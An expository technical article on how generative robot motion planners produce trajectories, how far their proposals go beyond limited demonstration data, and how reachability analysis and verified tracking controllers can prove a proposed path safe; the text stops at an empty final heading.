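# Validating novel behaviours proposed by generative models for safety-critical control

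## Generative models as proposers of control actions

Safety-critical control is the automatic control of machines whose failure can kill people or do serious damage. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) counts loss of life, property damage and environmental harm among such failures, and the definition in NASA's *SWE-205*, a handbook entry on classifying software, adds mission failure. The term covers passenger aircraft, road vehicles, medical devices and nuclear power plants. Engineers have traditionally derived the controllers of such machines from equations of motion. In recent years researchers have also used generative models, the machine-learning methods that produce images and text, to propose motions. Such a model learns from recorded or computed examples of behaviour but can propose a motion that nobody demonstrated, and someone then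 has to decide whether the machine should carry it out.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm at a sorting table that had to put two red blocks in a box while a person reached in for three green ones. The arm had to stand still whenever contact was possible. The model controlling it learned from 50 human demonstrations. From two camera images and the joint angles, it proposed a path about half a second long, made up of sixteen small joint movements of 33 milliseconds each. Copying competent behaviour did not teach the model the standstill rule. When the arm followed the proposals without any check, it finished the task in 77% of 30 runs but broke the rule in all 30, on average for two thirds of the time. A violation was any moment at which the arm moved while the space it could reach overlapped the space the person could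 reach, so it did not require contact.

### States, inputs and the safe set

Control engineers describe such a machine by its state x, the list of numbers that matter for what happens next. For the arm these are the joint angles and velocities and, because the rule concerns a person, the position of the person's hand. The input u is what the actuators receive. The disturbance w collects whatever the controller does not choose, such as friction or an unexpected load. A dynamics model f links one time step k to the next:

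x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) defines the control problem for a system whose initial state lies in a known set and whose disturbances stay within a known bound. At every step k, the controller must keep the state x(k) in the safe set S, which contains the states that violate no constraint. It must also bring the final state, x(K), into the goal set.

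Being in S now does not guarantee that the system can stay there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It violates no constraint yet, but it will hit the wall in about 14 milliseconds, and no brake can prevent that. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of the field is that actions that look harmless now can lead to states from which failure is unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues call S the constraint set and reserve "safe set" for the smaller set of states from which the controller can stay within the constraints for all time. Here S is the larger set, as in the work of Nath and colleagues.

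Membership of the smaller set depends on the brakes and the controller that uses them. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the closed loop, in which the system's actions change what it observes and does next, and that safety cannot be defined without a controller. In their sense, a proposed path is therefore neither safe nor unsafe until there is a controller to follow it.

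### How the models produce a trajectory

A generative model represents a probability distribution over trajectories, and each run draws one sample. A distribution is useful because people solve the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a model that outputs the average steers into the obstacle. The survey *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026) reports that diffusion and flow-matching models help avoid this averaging but add a considerable delay while they compute.

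A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, engineers add random noise to a recorded action sequence and adjust a neural network until it predicts the noise they added. In *VLS* (2026), a paper on steering robot policies, the network also receives the camera observation, the instruction and the noise step number. To generate a trajectory, the computer starts with pure noise in the shape of a trajectory, subtracts part of the predicted noise, and repeats. Römer and colleagues used ten passes on a real robot arm and a hundred in simulation. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) numbers the passes separately from the moments along the planned path. Each pass updates the whole path, so halfway through the computation the first and last waypoints are both only partly denoised. The path usually violates constraints in the early passes, when it is still noise.

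Flow matching replaces the discrete noise steps with a continuous flow. Imagine a straight line from a noise sample to a recorded action sequence. The velocity along that line is simply the difference between its two ends, and the network learns the average of such velocities at each point, given the observation. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, write one generation step as

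A(τ + 1/n) = A(τ) + (1/n) · v(A(τ), o, τ)

where A is the action sequence, o the observation, v the learned velocity, and τ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished actions) in n steps. Ten steps is the default in *Same Path, Less Time* (2026), a study of faster execution.

An autoregressive transformer generates a trajectory one element at a time, computing each from the ones before it. *Transformers for Trajectory Optimization with Application to Spacecraft Rendezvous* (Guffanti, D'Amico and Gammelli, 2023) describes one whose sequence has four entries per time step: the reward still to come (the negative of the remaining cost), the number of constraint violations still to come, the state, and the control input. An operator supplies the initial state, a target cost and a target number of violations, such as zero. The network conditions its predictions on these targets but does not enforce the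 violation target. The next state can be either predicted by the transformer or computed from the predicted control using the known equations of motion, but only the equations guarantee a physically consistent trajectory. A conventional optimiser then takes the result as a starting guess and imposes the constraints.

A vision-language model takes images and text and returns text, which can include coordinates. Nath and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro an instruction and a picture of a floor, then used straight lines to join the waypoints it returned. In one trial, a wheeled robot had to reach its target by driving over a food item while treating the other objects as obstacles. None of the other planners in their study could have accepted such an instruction. However, the waypoints are only positions and don't account for how sharply the robot can turn.

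These families can also be combined, as in a vision-language-action model, where a vision-language network processes the scene and the instruction, and another component, often a flow-matching model, turns the result into motor actions. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes diffusion planners, which generate whole trajectories, from diffusion policies, which generate the next action. The distinction is less clear on real robots, because most diffusion policies there generate a short sequence of actions.

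### Action chunks and replanning

Large models are slow compared with the machines they control. Black and colleagues cite π0, a vision-language-action model with three billion parameters that is meant to produce one action every 20 milliseconds. On a desktop graphics card, it needs 46 milliseconds to process its inputs before denoising begins. OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters, took at least 321 milliseconds per run even after other researchers tuned it for speed.

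The common remedy is the action chunk. The model generates H actions together, the robot executes the first s, often about half, and the model generates a new chunk from a fresh observation. The sorting arm executed six of its sixteen actions, so it had a new path every fifth of a second. A large s makes the robot slow to react, while a small s makes it switch more often between different ways of doing the task, which makes its motion jerky.

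Computing time complicates this further. In synchronous execution, the robot stands still while the model runs. In asynchronous execution, the model computes the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one. This removes the pause, but the new chunk is based on an old observation. *FutureRTC* (2026) describes this as a misalignment between prediction and execution. The length of the delay matters near people, because a hand moving at one metre per second travels 32 centimetres in 321 milliseconds.

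Black and colleagues illustrate another hazard with an arm whose current chunk passes above an obstacle, while the next chunk passes below it and arrives seven steps late. Jumping from one to the other requires a violent acceleration, and averaging the two gives poor actions for the same reason that averaging the demonstrators did. Their method, real-time chunking, fixes the actions that will run before the new chunk is ready and has the model fill in the rest to match, with the old chunk's influence gradually fading. It let a two-armed robot light a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds. The method makes the motion continuous, but a smooth path can still lead to where the hand is now.

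Such pauses and jolts also make the robot move in ways that the demonstrations never contained. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in use. Some shifts come from outside the system. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that recognising a new cup does not establish how to grip it, and that one arm may be unable to reach what another can. In a closed loop, the system also causes its own shifts, because a slightly wrong movement changes the next camera image, and errors can then compound.

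### Proposal, command and executed trajectory

Robotics papers use "trajectory" for several different objects, and a result about one does not automatically hold for the others. The proposal is the model's output, a sequence p(1), …, p(K) of planned positions or actions. The command u(k) is what the actuators receive after any check or conversion. Hobbs and colleagues separate the main controller's "desired" input from the "actual" input in the same way. The executed trajectory x(1), …, x(K) is the path the machine takes. Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) note in *FailureGen* that the movement measured in robot recordings can differ from the movement the software commanded.

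A planner's safety rate means little unless we know how its paths were followed. Nath and colleagues took 126 paths from a diffusion planner for a simulated quadcopter. When the quadcopter executed them open loop, without correcting for errors, 78.5% were safe. When a small tracking controller followed them with feedback, 94.4% were safe. For 108 paths from a flow-matching planner, the figures were 68.5% and 81.5%. Feedback helped in this case, but a controller that cuts corners could cause a collision even when the planned path is clear.

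The proposed actions and the executed motion can also differ in timing alone. In tests with no person at the table, Römer and colleagues compared sending the arm's actions directly to the motors with first fitting a smooth, time-optimised trajectory through them. Fitting the trajectory cut the average duration from 25.2 to 21.7 seconds and left the success rate at 93%. When a person is nearby, that difference in timing may determine whether there is a collision.

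### How a proposal can fail

Some proposals are infeasible because the dynamics or the actuators rule them out. According to Nath and colleagues, such proposals are typical of generative planners, since nothing forces a sequence of sampled positions to obey the dynamics f. A model that outputs actions avoids this problem, but they add that action sequences are less continuous and that models predict them poorly.

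Other proposals are feasible but unsafe. Xiao and colleagues show a diffusion planner whose path violates the constraints of a maze. When Nath and colleagues' tracking controller followed paths from the vision-language model in one obstacle-filled simulated scene, only 16% of 50 trials were safe. A single scene is weak evidence about vision-language models in general, but the result shows that a plausible path can be far from usable.

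A misread scene is harder to catch. Gao and colleagues describe a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp unsuitable or the movement late, and it is impossible to tell which from the outcome alone. A safety check often relies on the same perception as the model. If the cameras locate a hand 20 centimetres from its true position, both the path and the boundary of S go around the wrong spot, and the check passes. The guarantees of Römer and colleagues therefore assume a known limit on the error in measured positions.

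Finally, a proposal can be safe and still fail at the task. An arm that never moves, for example, obeys the standstill rule. A robot can go through all the motions of washing a cup and leave it dirty, so Gao and colleagues want a separate, observable test of cleanliness. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that it meets the user's needs. The failures fall roughly into these two groups. Given f and S, an engineer can verify that a path is feasible and safe. Validation must check whether S describes the real room and whether the path does what the user wanted.

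### Scarce data and unverifiable networks

Collecting data on physical robots takes time, equipment, energy and human effort to supervise and reset each attempt, according to Gao and colleagues, and a failed attempt may damage something. Large collections of demonstrations across many robots exist, but there are few demonstrations for a particular task, such as the 50 for the sorting arm. Santhosh and colleagues had 80 recordings of an industrial handling task, of which 45 were clean and 35 contained a missed pickup, a slip or a drop.

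That is an unusually high share of failures. Robot datasets contain far more successes than failures, according to *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), and *Failing Forward* (2026) sets out to change the conventional recipe, in which a vision-language-action model learns only from successful demonstrations. Such a model has no examples of where a working behaviour stops working. The missing examples do seem to be informative. Santhosh and colleagues generated 75 synthetic video clips of failures and added them to the training data of a failure detector, which then found 33 of 36 real failures instead of 28. The comparison is preliminary and covers one task.

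Verification software can analyse a small network directly, without needing examples. It takes a range of inputs and computes bounds that are certain to contain every possible output. However, each layer loosens the bounds, and in a closed loop this looseness carries over from one time step to the next. Nath and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred neurons, while generative planners often contain millions of parameters. They give an example near this limit, a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons each, whose computed bounds grew without end although its actual trajectories stayed within a small region. Such bounds cannot rule out a collision, even when none is possible. Diffusion planners are even harder to verify because each proposal takes many passes through the network. Camera input adds another difficulty because someone would have to specify mathematically which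 images show a person reaching across a table.

Engineers therefore collect several kinds of evidence, which show different things. Experiments on the training data show how far a proposal departs from recorded behaviour. A proof covers every permitted initial state and disturbance, provided that f and the bound on w are correct, whereas a safety filter applies only to the next action. In simulation, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure, which is the figure that matters for certification. Physical trials test f itself, and trials under changed conditions measure how well performance holds up away from the training data. Mission reports record what one system did in service. Regulatory approval means that an authority has accepted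 the case for running the system under stated conditions, called its operational design domain. The checking software must meet the same standard of proof, because NASA's criteria also class software that detects or mitigates a hazard as safety-critical.

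## How new the proposals are when training data is limited

A model can propose a motion that repeats a demonstration, joins pieces of several demonstrations, falls between two of them, or goes beyond them all. The last three count as novel, but they require very different amounts of work to validate.

### Grades of novelty

If the model for the sorting arm outputs one of its 50 demonstrations unchanged, the output is a replay. The motors can perform the motion, because they did so during the demonstration. The validator still has to check the present state, such as whether the block is in the same place and whether a hand is in the way.

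A recombination might take a robot arm's reach from one demonstration and its placement from another. No demonstration covers the join between them, so the arm may begin the placement with a speed or grip that no demonstrated placement started from. Checking the two pieces separately could also miss a breach of limits that apply to the whole run, such as those on total time or energy.

An interpolation lies between demonstrations, for example when the cup stands halfway between two recorded positions and the model blends the two grasps. The blend is safe if the dynamics are linear and the permitted states and inputs form convex sets, meaning sets that contain the straight line between any two of their points. With linear dynamics, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), the average of two feasible trajectories also obeys the dynamics, and convexity keeps that average within the limits. An obstacle makes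 the set of permitted states non-convex, so averaging two paths that pass it on opposite sides can produce a path that hits it. The validator therefore has to examine the space between the demonstrations.

A proposal extrapolates when, for example, a cup stands outside the recorded area or a load is heavier than any the demonstrators lifted. The recordings don't bound what can happen in these cases, so the evidence has to come from a trusted dynamics model or a physical trial. With camera input, it is hard to tell interpolation from extrapolation, because nobody can list the images that lie "between" the recorded ones.

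### Diffusion policies as lookup tables

A diffusion policy trained on few demonstrations may do little more than replay them. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that engineers typically train these policies on 50 to 200 demonstrations, use networks with over 100 million parameters, and continue long after the error on held-out data has begun to rise. Such overfitting usually harms performance, yet the resulting robots work well. They propose that the policy acts as a lookup table, matching the current image to the nearest training image and outputting the actions recorded with it.

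To test this, they recorded one demonstration of an arm grasping a cup at each of 30 evenly spaced positions, leaving a square in the middle of the workspace empty. Using one demonstration per position ruled out confusion between different ways of grasping the same cup. A fixed camera and a wrist camera supplied the images. After training, they placed the cup at the recorded positions and between them, then moved it slowly across the empty square and out of the fixed camera's view. They also left it at a recorded position and changed the scene by adding tape or a hammer, altering the lighting, or replacing the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

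Their similarity score compares the output r with its nearest training sequence, 1, and the second nearest, 2:

S = 1 − d(r, 1) / d(1, 2)

Here d is the average distance between matched points, and S is a score, not the safe set. An exact copy scores 1, and a path halfway between the two sequences scores 0.5. If the output lies 2 millimetres from the nearest sequence, and that sequence lies 40 millimetres from the next, the score is 0.95.

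The scores were close to 1 at the recorded positions. When the cup stood between recorded positions, the policy produced a path close to one of the neighbouring grasps rather than a blend of them. With distractions in view, its outputs concentrated on one or two training sequences. It also produced a recorded grasp when shown the pictures of the cat and the dog.

The score measures copying, not quality, and He and colleagues do not claim that the copied sequence was the right one. In a comparison across seven altered scenes, the diffusion policy copied the wrong demonstration in two. The score also depends on how far apart the demonstrations are, so scores from sparse and dense datasets are hard to compare. If the demonstrations were 4 millimetres apart, the same 2-millimetre deviation would score 0.5.

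If the policy works like a lookup table, a real lookup table should perform about as well. He et al. built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). A small network turns the two camera images and the gripper's pose into a short list of numbers. During training, it learns to give similar lists to altered copies of the same scene and different lists to different scenes. When the robot runs, the software finds the stored list most similar to the current one and plays back the actions recorded with it. If no stored list is similar enough, it raises an alarm, so ALT also serves as a simple detector of unfamiliar states.

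ALT and the diffusion policy both completed every grasp at the recorded positions, and a search that compared raw pixels completed 63.3%. ALT needed about 9 milliseconds and 45.5 megabytes, while the diffusion policy needed 2.65 seconds and 5.3 gigabytes. Copying is enough to succeed at positions the robot has already seen, so equal success does not prove that the two work in the same way, and the copied paths are better evidence that they do.

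If the policy only replayed its training data, validation would be easier, because an engineer could inspect 30 recorded grasps one by one. But the experiment covers one small task, and nothing in the network guarantees that its next output will be a copy. A later version of the study, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, compared three kinds of model on the same data. The diffusion policy copied its training data, whereas ACT, a transformer that outputs short sequences of actions, interpolated but performed poorly in unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, an extensively pretrained vision-language-action model, interpolated and remained robust. He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about GR00T in their conference slides, *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, where they describe a mixture of interpolation and memorisation in unfamiliar scenes.

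### How data and training time affect copying

In a toy experiment, He and colleagues trained a network with about 9.5 million parameters on 20 points from the outline of a star, and its outputs landed on those 20 points. With 100,000 points, the same network reproduced the whole outline. On other shapes, it sometimes filled in short gaps where the training points were close together, but not long ones. A model trained on a single dataset can therefore interpolate in some regions and copy its training points in others.

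Training time also affects how new the proposals are. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained two diffusion policies for a simulated threading task on separate sets of 200 demonstrations, then gave both the same held-out observations and initial noise. During training, the two policies' outputs first became more alike and later diverged, while each policy's outputs moved closer to its own training set. Error on held-out data rose most for observations with few similar training examples.

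Sun and colleagues also found that with longer training, average success could hold steady or improve while success from difficult starting positions declined. A validator who looks only at the average would miss this decline, and the difficult positions may be the ones that matter for safety.

### Planners that produce new combinations

Other experiments do show recombination. *What Do You Need for Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Planning?* (Clark and Shkurti, 2025) studies planners that generate a whole path at once. It describes each path by its components, such as the intersections it visits in a maze or the position of each cube in a stack. A path counts as memorised if a single training path contains all its components, and as novel otherwise. The maze dataset held 316 of roughly 705,000 possible routes, and the stacking dataset held 100 of 720 possible orders.

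Two standard networks, a convolutional U-Net and a transformer called DiT, mostly reproduced training paths. Clark and Shkurti then built Eq-Net, which has two properties that encourage it to recombine parts of those paths. It has a local receptive field, so each denoising pass adjusts a point using only nearby points. It is also shift equivariant, so it treats a movement the same way wherever it occurs in the sequence. A pick that appeared only at the start of the training paths can therefore appear at the end of a new one. On a real robot arm with only three training paths, Eq-Net completed a new combination in 77 of 100 attempts, while U-Net and DiT never did.

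*Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models* (2025) explains why locality helps. A network that sees the whole plan learns which starts go with which goals and performs poorly on new pairings. A local network learns only that neighbouring states should fit together, so it does not favour any overall route. This is also hazardous, because every step can look normal while the whole route leads somewhere forbidden.

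In the maze, the share of novel routes rose from 80% to 97% when Clark and Shkurti changed Eq-Net to use smaller windows, but the number of routes that failed to reach the goal also rose, from 5 to 35 in 1,000.

Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025) explicitly join pieces of trajectories in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*. Their model, CompDiffuser, learns from trajectories that cross at most four blocks of a maze, then plans routes of up to 30 blocks. It generates overlapping chunks and adjusts each one to its neighbours in every denoising pass. A simulated walking robot reached its goal in 96% of trials in a medium maze, 86% in a large one and 65% in a giant one. Without replanning, success in the giant maze fell to 27%. In the same maze, success was 28% when the model planned the joint positions and velocities as well as the route.

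Plans assembled from chunks are weakest where the chunks join. Luo and colleagues warn that errors can build up along a long chain of chunks and make the plan infeasible. When Clark and Shkurti ran their own version of CompDiffuser, poor overlaps between chunks often steered the agent into obstacles. A validator should therefore check the overlaps at a finer time step than the rest of the plan, and should not assume that the whole plan has a precedent in the training data because each chunk does.

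### Why the findings differ

The findings differ partly because the researchers compared different things. He et al. compared short action sequences with recorded ones, while Clark and Shkurti asked whether the whole executed path had a precedent. A policy can copy every short sequence and still take the robot along a route that nobody demonstrated, because it chooses again after each new observation. Clark and Shkurti found that a diffusion policy recombined demonstrated behaviour well, and they attribute this to frequent replanning.

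How new the proposals are also depends on the amount of training data. In the maze, Eq-Net began to recombine training paths when it had about 56 of them, DiT at about 560 and U-Net at about 5,600. Around these thresholds, the share of completed routes dipped slightly before recovering. More data can temporarily make a planner less dependable just as it begins to propose new routes, so an engineer should not rely on test results from a version trained on less data.

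The tasks also differ, since the cup policy worked from camera images while Clark and Shkurti's planners mostly handled two or four numbers per step, in settings the researchers had designed so that pieces could be recombined. In a kitchen or on a road, many combinations of individually sensible actions are forbidden. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* reports similarly uneven results for images. Its models could draw more objects than any training picture contained, but only in some settings.

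### How small errors compound

Even a policy that only copies will copy imperfectly, and in a closed loop each error changes the next state. Let ε be the probability that the model chooses a wrong action in a state the demonstrator would have visited, and let T be the number of steps. Until its first mistake, the model stays in such states, so the chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. After that, it may be in a state that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case every remaining action is wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is then at most

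ε(T + (T−1) + … + 1) = εT(T+1)/2

which is of order εT². If the system instead returns to familiar states after each mistake and the error rate there stays at ε, the bound is of order εT.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 500 (about 16 seconds of motion at the sorting arm's 33 milliseconds per action), the usual form of the first bound, εT², gives 250 wrong steps, while εT gives 0.5. A validator can't judge whether a run will be safe from a limit of 250 wrong steps out of 500. At 1,000 steps, that bound equals the length of the run and rules out nothing. Even the better bound, εT, allows one mistake in every two runs. Reducing that to one in a thousand runs would require an ε of two in a million.

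One way to obtain the better bound is to let the learner act and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, as in DAgger. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study learning without this help in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They note that when actions are discrete, like moves on a chessboard, earlier theory limits the growth of errors to a polynomial in T. That limit holds only if the learner matches the expert's action exactly with high probability. A joint angle is a real number and will almost never match exactly, so the argument fails for most robots.

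Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, a deviation of 0.1 millimetres that grows by 5% per step reaches 13 millimetres after 100 steps and 1.7 metres after 200. The theorem holds even for some stable systems, where disturbances die away on their own, and even when the expert is smooth and deterministic. It applies to any learning method that uses only the expert's data and produces a smooth, deterministic policy, with or without added noise that doesn't depend on the state.

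The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own system but destabilise the other. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would not imitate either expert. A learner that imitates well therefore risks applying the wrong corrections, which amplify its errors. In a simulation of such a system, sending no input eventually gave smaller errors than every learned policy.

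This is a worst case, and there are ways around it. Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary imitation can work if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. In their simulation, a diffusion policy did better than plain regression, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight helped further. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies, longer chunks and more varied data. However, longer chunks slow the robot's reactions. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that if the system itself is unstable, no method based on demonstrations alone can avoid exponential error growth in general.

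### Familiar actions and likely actions

The next state depends on the present state as well as the action, so an action that was safe in one state may be unsafe in another. Following a given curve at 90 kilometres per hour takes nine times the sideways grip it takes at 30, because sideways acceleration grows with the square of the speed. A steering angle that was harmless in every recording can therefore make the car skid at a higher speed. The grasp that the cup policy produced from a picture of a cat also resembled motions in its training data, but the picture contained no information about where the cup was. A test that compares only actions with the training data would have passed that grasp.

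A validator has to check whether the training data contain the proposed action in a similar state, and whether the recorded state includes everything relevant to safety. If the demonstrators always worked alone, none of their recordings shows what happens when a person reaches across the table. A new action, such as stopping early with plenty of space around the arm, may still be safe.

The model's own likelihood, p(A | o), is the probability it assigns to the action sequence A given the observation o. This probability is unsuitable as a safety score because it does not depend on the safe set. The sorting arm, for example, did not learn the standstill rule from competent demonstrations. A high likelihood also does not show that the observation is familiar. In the cup experiment, the policy responded to unfamiliar images with one or two recorded sequences, so a score based on likelihood could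 well have been high for the images least like its training data.

The available measurements are also discouraging. A diffusion model is trained to minimise an error called the denoising loss, which is commonly used as a stand-in for likelihood. Sun and colleagues describe this loss as often a poor indicator of closed-loop performance, and they instead chose between versions of a policy by the error of its actions on held-out demonstrations. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2026) found that, on common imitation benchmarks, a simple two-step regression policy performed essentially as well as policies based on flow matching. They conclude that fitting the distribution matters less for control than people had believed. If a policy can work well without an accurate distribution, its success is not evidence that its probabilities are accurate.

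A low likelihood can still show that a proposal is unusual for the model, but a likelihood threshold could reject a rare emergency stop and accept a common grasp that passes through someone's hand.

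## Proving that a proposed trajectory is safe

A simulation follows one path from one starting state under one sequence of disturbances, while reachability analysis covers all possible paths together. An engineer specifies the set of possible starting states and a bound on the disturbance w, and software computes the reachable set R(k), which contains every state the system could occupy at time step k. If every R(k) lies inside the safe set S, no permitted starting state or disturbance can cause a violation.

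For a nonlinear system with a neural network in the loop, computing R(k) exactly is intractable. The software instead computes an over-approximation, a larger set of simple shape, usually a box, that is certain to contain R(k). If the over-approximation stays inside S, so does R(k). If it crosses the boundary of S, the system may be unsafe or the over-approximation may just be too large, and the computation can't distinguish these cases.

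### A tracking error worked by hand

Suppose a robot follows a fixed plan that passes 0.15 metres from a wall. Let e(k) be its sideways distance from the plan at step k. The controller halves this error at every step, while a disturbance adds to it:

e(k+1) = 0.5e(k) + w(k)

The robot starts within 0.10 metres of the plan, and the disturbance w never exceeds 0.02 metres in either direction. In the worst case, the disturbance always pushes the robot further from the plan, so the largest possible error E follows E(k+1) = 0.5E(k) + 0.02. Starting from 0.10, E falls to 0.07, 0.055 and 0.0475, then approaches 0.04. It never reaches 0.15, so the plan passes for every starting error and disturbance within these bounds, however long the run.

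If the floor is slippery and the true disturbance can reach 0.08 metres, the largest possible error rises from 0.10 to 0.13, 0.145 and then 0.1525, exceeding the clearance at the third step. The original proof is correct but no longer applies to this robot. A collision isn't certain, because it would take several disturbances in a row near the maximum, all in the same direction.

If W is the bound on the disturbance, the error bound tends to 2W, so the plan tolerates any W up to 0.075 metres. This limit is more useful than a verdict of "safe" because an engineer can compare it with measured disturbances.

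### Linear bounds on a neural network

The controller in this example is a single multiplication, but when the controller is a neural network, the software has to bound its output over a whole box of inputs. Most tools do this by bound propagation. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced a widely used version, CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

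A network alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function, which it applies to each neuron separately. Weighted sums are easy to bound, so the difficulty lies in the nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which outputs y when y is positive and zero otherwise. CROWN first works out the range of each neuron's input, from l to u. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, ReLU is a straight line there and nothing is lost. If the range includes zero, CROWN encloses the bent function between two straight lines:

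αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve. The slope α of the lower line can be anything from 0 to 1, and CROWN chooses it separately for each neuron to keep the gap small.

The software then works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with its upper line where the neuron's weight is positive and with its lower line where the weight is negative. It does the same for the layer before, and so on until it reaches the input. After repeating the process for the lower bound, it has two linear functions that enclose the network f over the whole box:

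Ax + a ≤ f(x) ≤ Bx + b

A linear function takes its largest value over a box at a corner, and a formula gives that value directly, so the software needs no search. Zhang and colleagues could bound a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. Reluplex, an exact tool, could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons.

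### Why the bounds loosen

If a neuron's input y lies between −1 and 1, the line that bounds ReLU from above is 0.5 at y = 0, where ReLU itself is 0. Doubling both limits doubles this gap. A loose bound in one layer widens the input ranges in the next, which makes the gaps there larger too.

Better bounding lines help only up to a point. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports experiments in which even the best layer-by-layer relaxation left loose bounds. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past this limit with tighter inequalities for single neurons. Today's leading tools also use branch and bound, which splits the problem into one case where a neuron's input is positive and another where it is negative, so that ReLU is exactly linear in each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International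 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best performers combined branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors.

A closed loop is another source of loose bounds, as the tracking example shows. The robot's error changes according to e(k+1) = e(k) + u(k) + w(k), and the controller sets u = −0.5e. If the software stores only the ranges of e (±0.10) and u (±0.05), it loses the fact that u always opposes e. Adding the ranges gives an error of up to 0.17 metres after one step and 0.275 after two, when the true bounds are 0.07 and 0.055, so the software would reject a safe plan at the first step.

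Linear bounds avoid this, because they keep u as a function of e and the two terms partly cancel. With a neural controller the cancellation is incomplete, and the remaining looseness builds up over the run. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, Shen and Chou (2026) measured the effect for a simulated quadcopter by comparing the volume of each computed set with an estimate from dense sampling. The median ratio was 1.9 at the basic horizon. At five times that horizon it was 18.6, excluding the 42% of runs whose bounds became infinite. Splitting the starting set into eight parts and bounding each separately reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite bounds to 24%.

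Nath and colleagues' limit of a few hundred neurons for verification tools applies to closed loops of this kind. The tools can handle far larger networks when they check only a single pass. One of the competition's benchmarks uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but it tests only whether small changes to one photograph, sometimes to a single pixel, alter the label. Another tests robot vision against camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. The benchmark that covers the entire state space of a control task uses systems with only two to six state variables. To judge whether a proof is feasible, we therefore need to know how large the input set is and how often the loop repeats, as well as the number of parameters.

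### Verifying the tracking controller

Nath and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology verify a small controller that follows the generative planner's output, rather than bound the planner itself. They call their method SaGe-MP (Safe Generative Motion Planning).

The method first samples one plan, p(1), …, p(K), and holds it fixed. The plan is then just a list of numbers, however large the planner is. A quick check discards plans that touch an obstacle or miss the goal.

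A tracking controller π then follows the plan. At every step it receives the differences between the robot's present state and the next N points of the plan, and outputs the control input. The planner has already chosen the route, so the controller only needs to correct local errors and can have fewer than about 100 neurons. Most experiments used two hidden layers of eight neurons each. Nath and colleagues train the controller by simulating it along example plans and penalising tracking errors and breaches of the state and control limits. This requires a differentiable dynamics model f. One trained controller works for many plans, including infeasible ones, because the robot's actual path comes from f and therefore always obeys the dynamics.

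Next, the software unrolls the closed loop. It inserts the controller into the dynamics,

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(p(k+1) − x(k), …, p(k+N) − x(k)), w(k))

and repeats this for all K steps, 100 in the experiments. The result is one long computation that leads from the starting state and the disturbances to every later state. A bound-propagation library called auto_LiRPA puts linear bounds on each x(k), and their largest and smallest values form a box around the reachable set. Bounding the whole run at once takes more computing than going step by step, but it preserves the relations between successive states that storing only ranges would lose.

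SaGe-MP accepts the plan only if the box lies inside S at every step and inside the goal set at the last step. Acceptance therefore proves that the robot stays safe and reaches the goal.

Accepted plans go into a library with their boxes. When the robot is running, the planner proposes a new plan from the current state. The software finds the stored plan with the smallest total squared distance from the proposal, and the robot follows that plan instead of the proposal. If the planner finds a gap between obstacles that no stored plan uses, the robot will take some other route.

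Nath and colleagues prove how many samples it takes for this substitute to be close. Let q be the probability that the planner draws a plan within a chosen small distance of the current proposal. After C independent draws, the library contains such a plan with probability at least 1 − exp(−qC). The theorem holds for systems without disturbances and requires the nearby plans to be verifiable too. Reaching a probability of 95% takes about 3/q draws, so unusual proposals, which have a smaller q, need more computing. At two minutes per plan, the 300 draws needed when q is 0.01 take about ten hours, while a q of 0.0001 would take the same computer six weeks.

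### Results in simulation and on a robot

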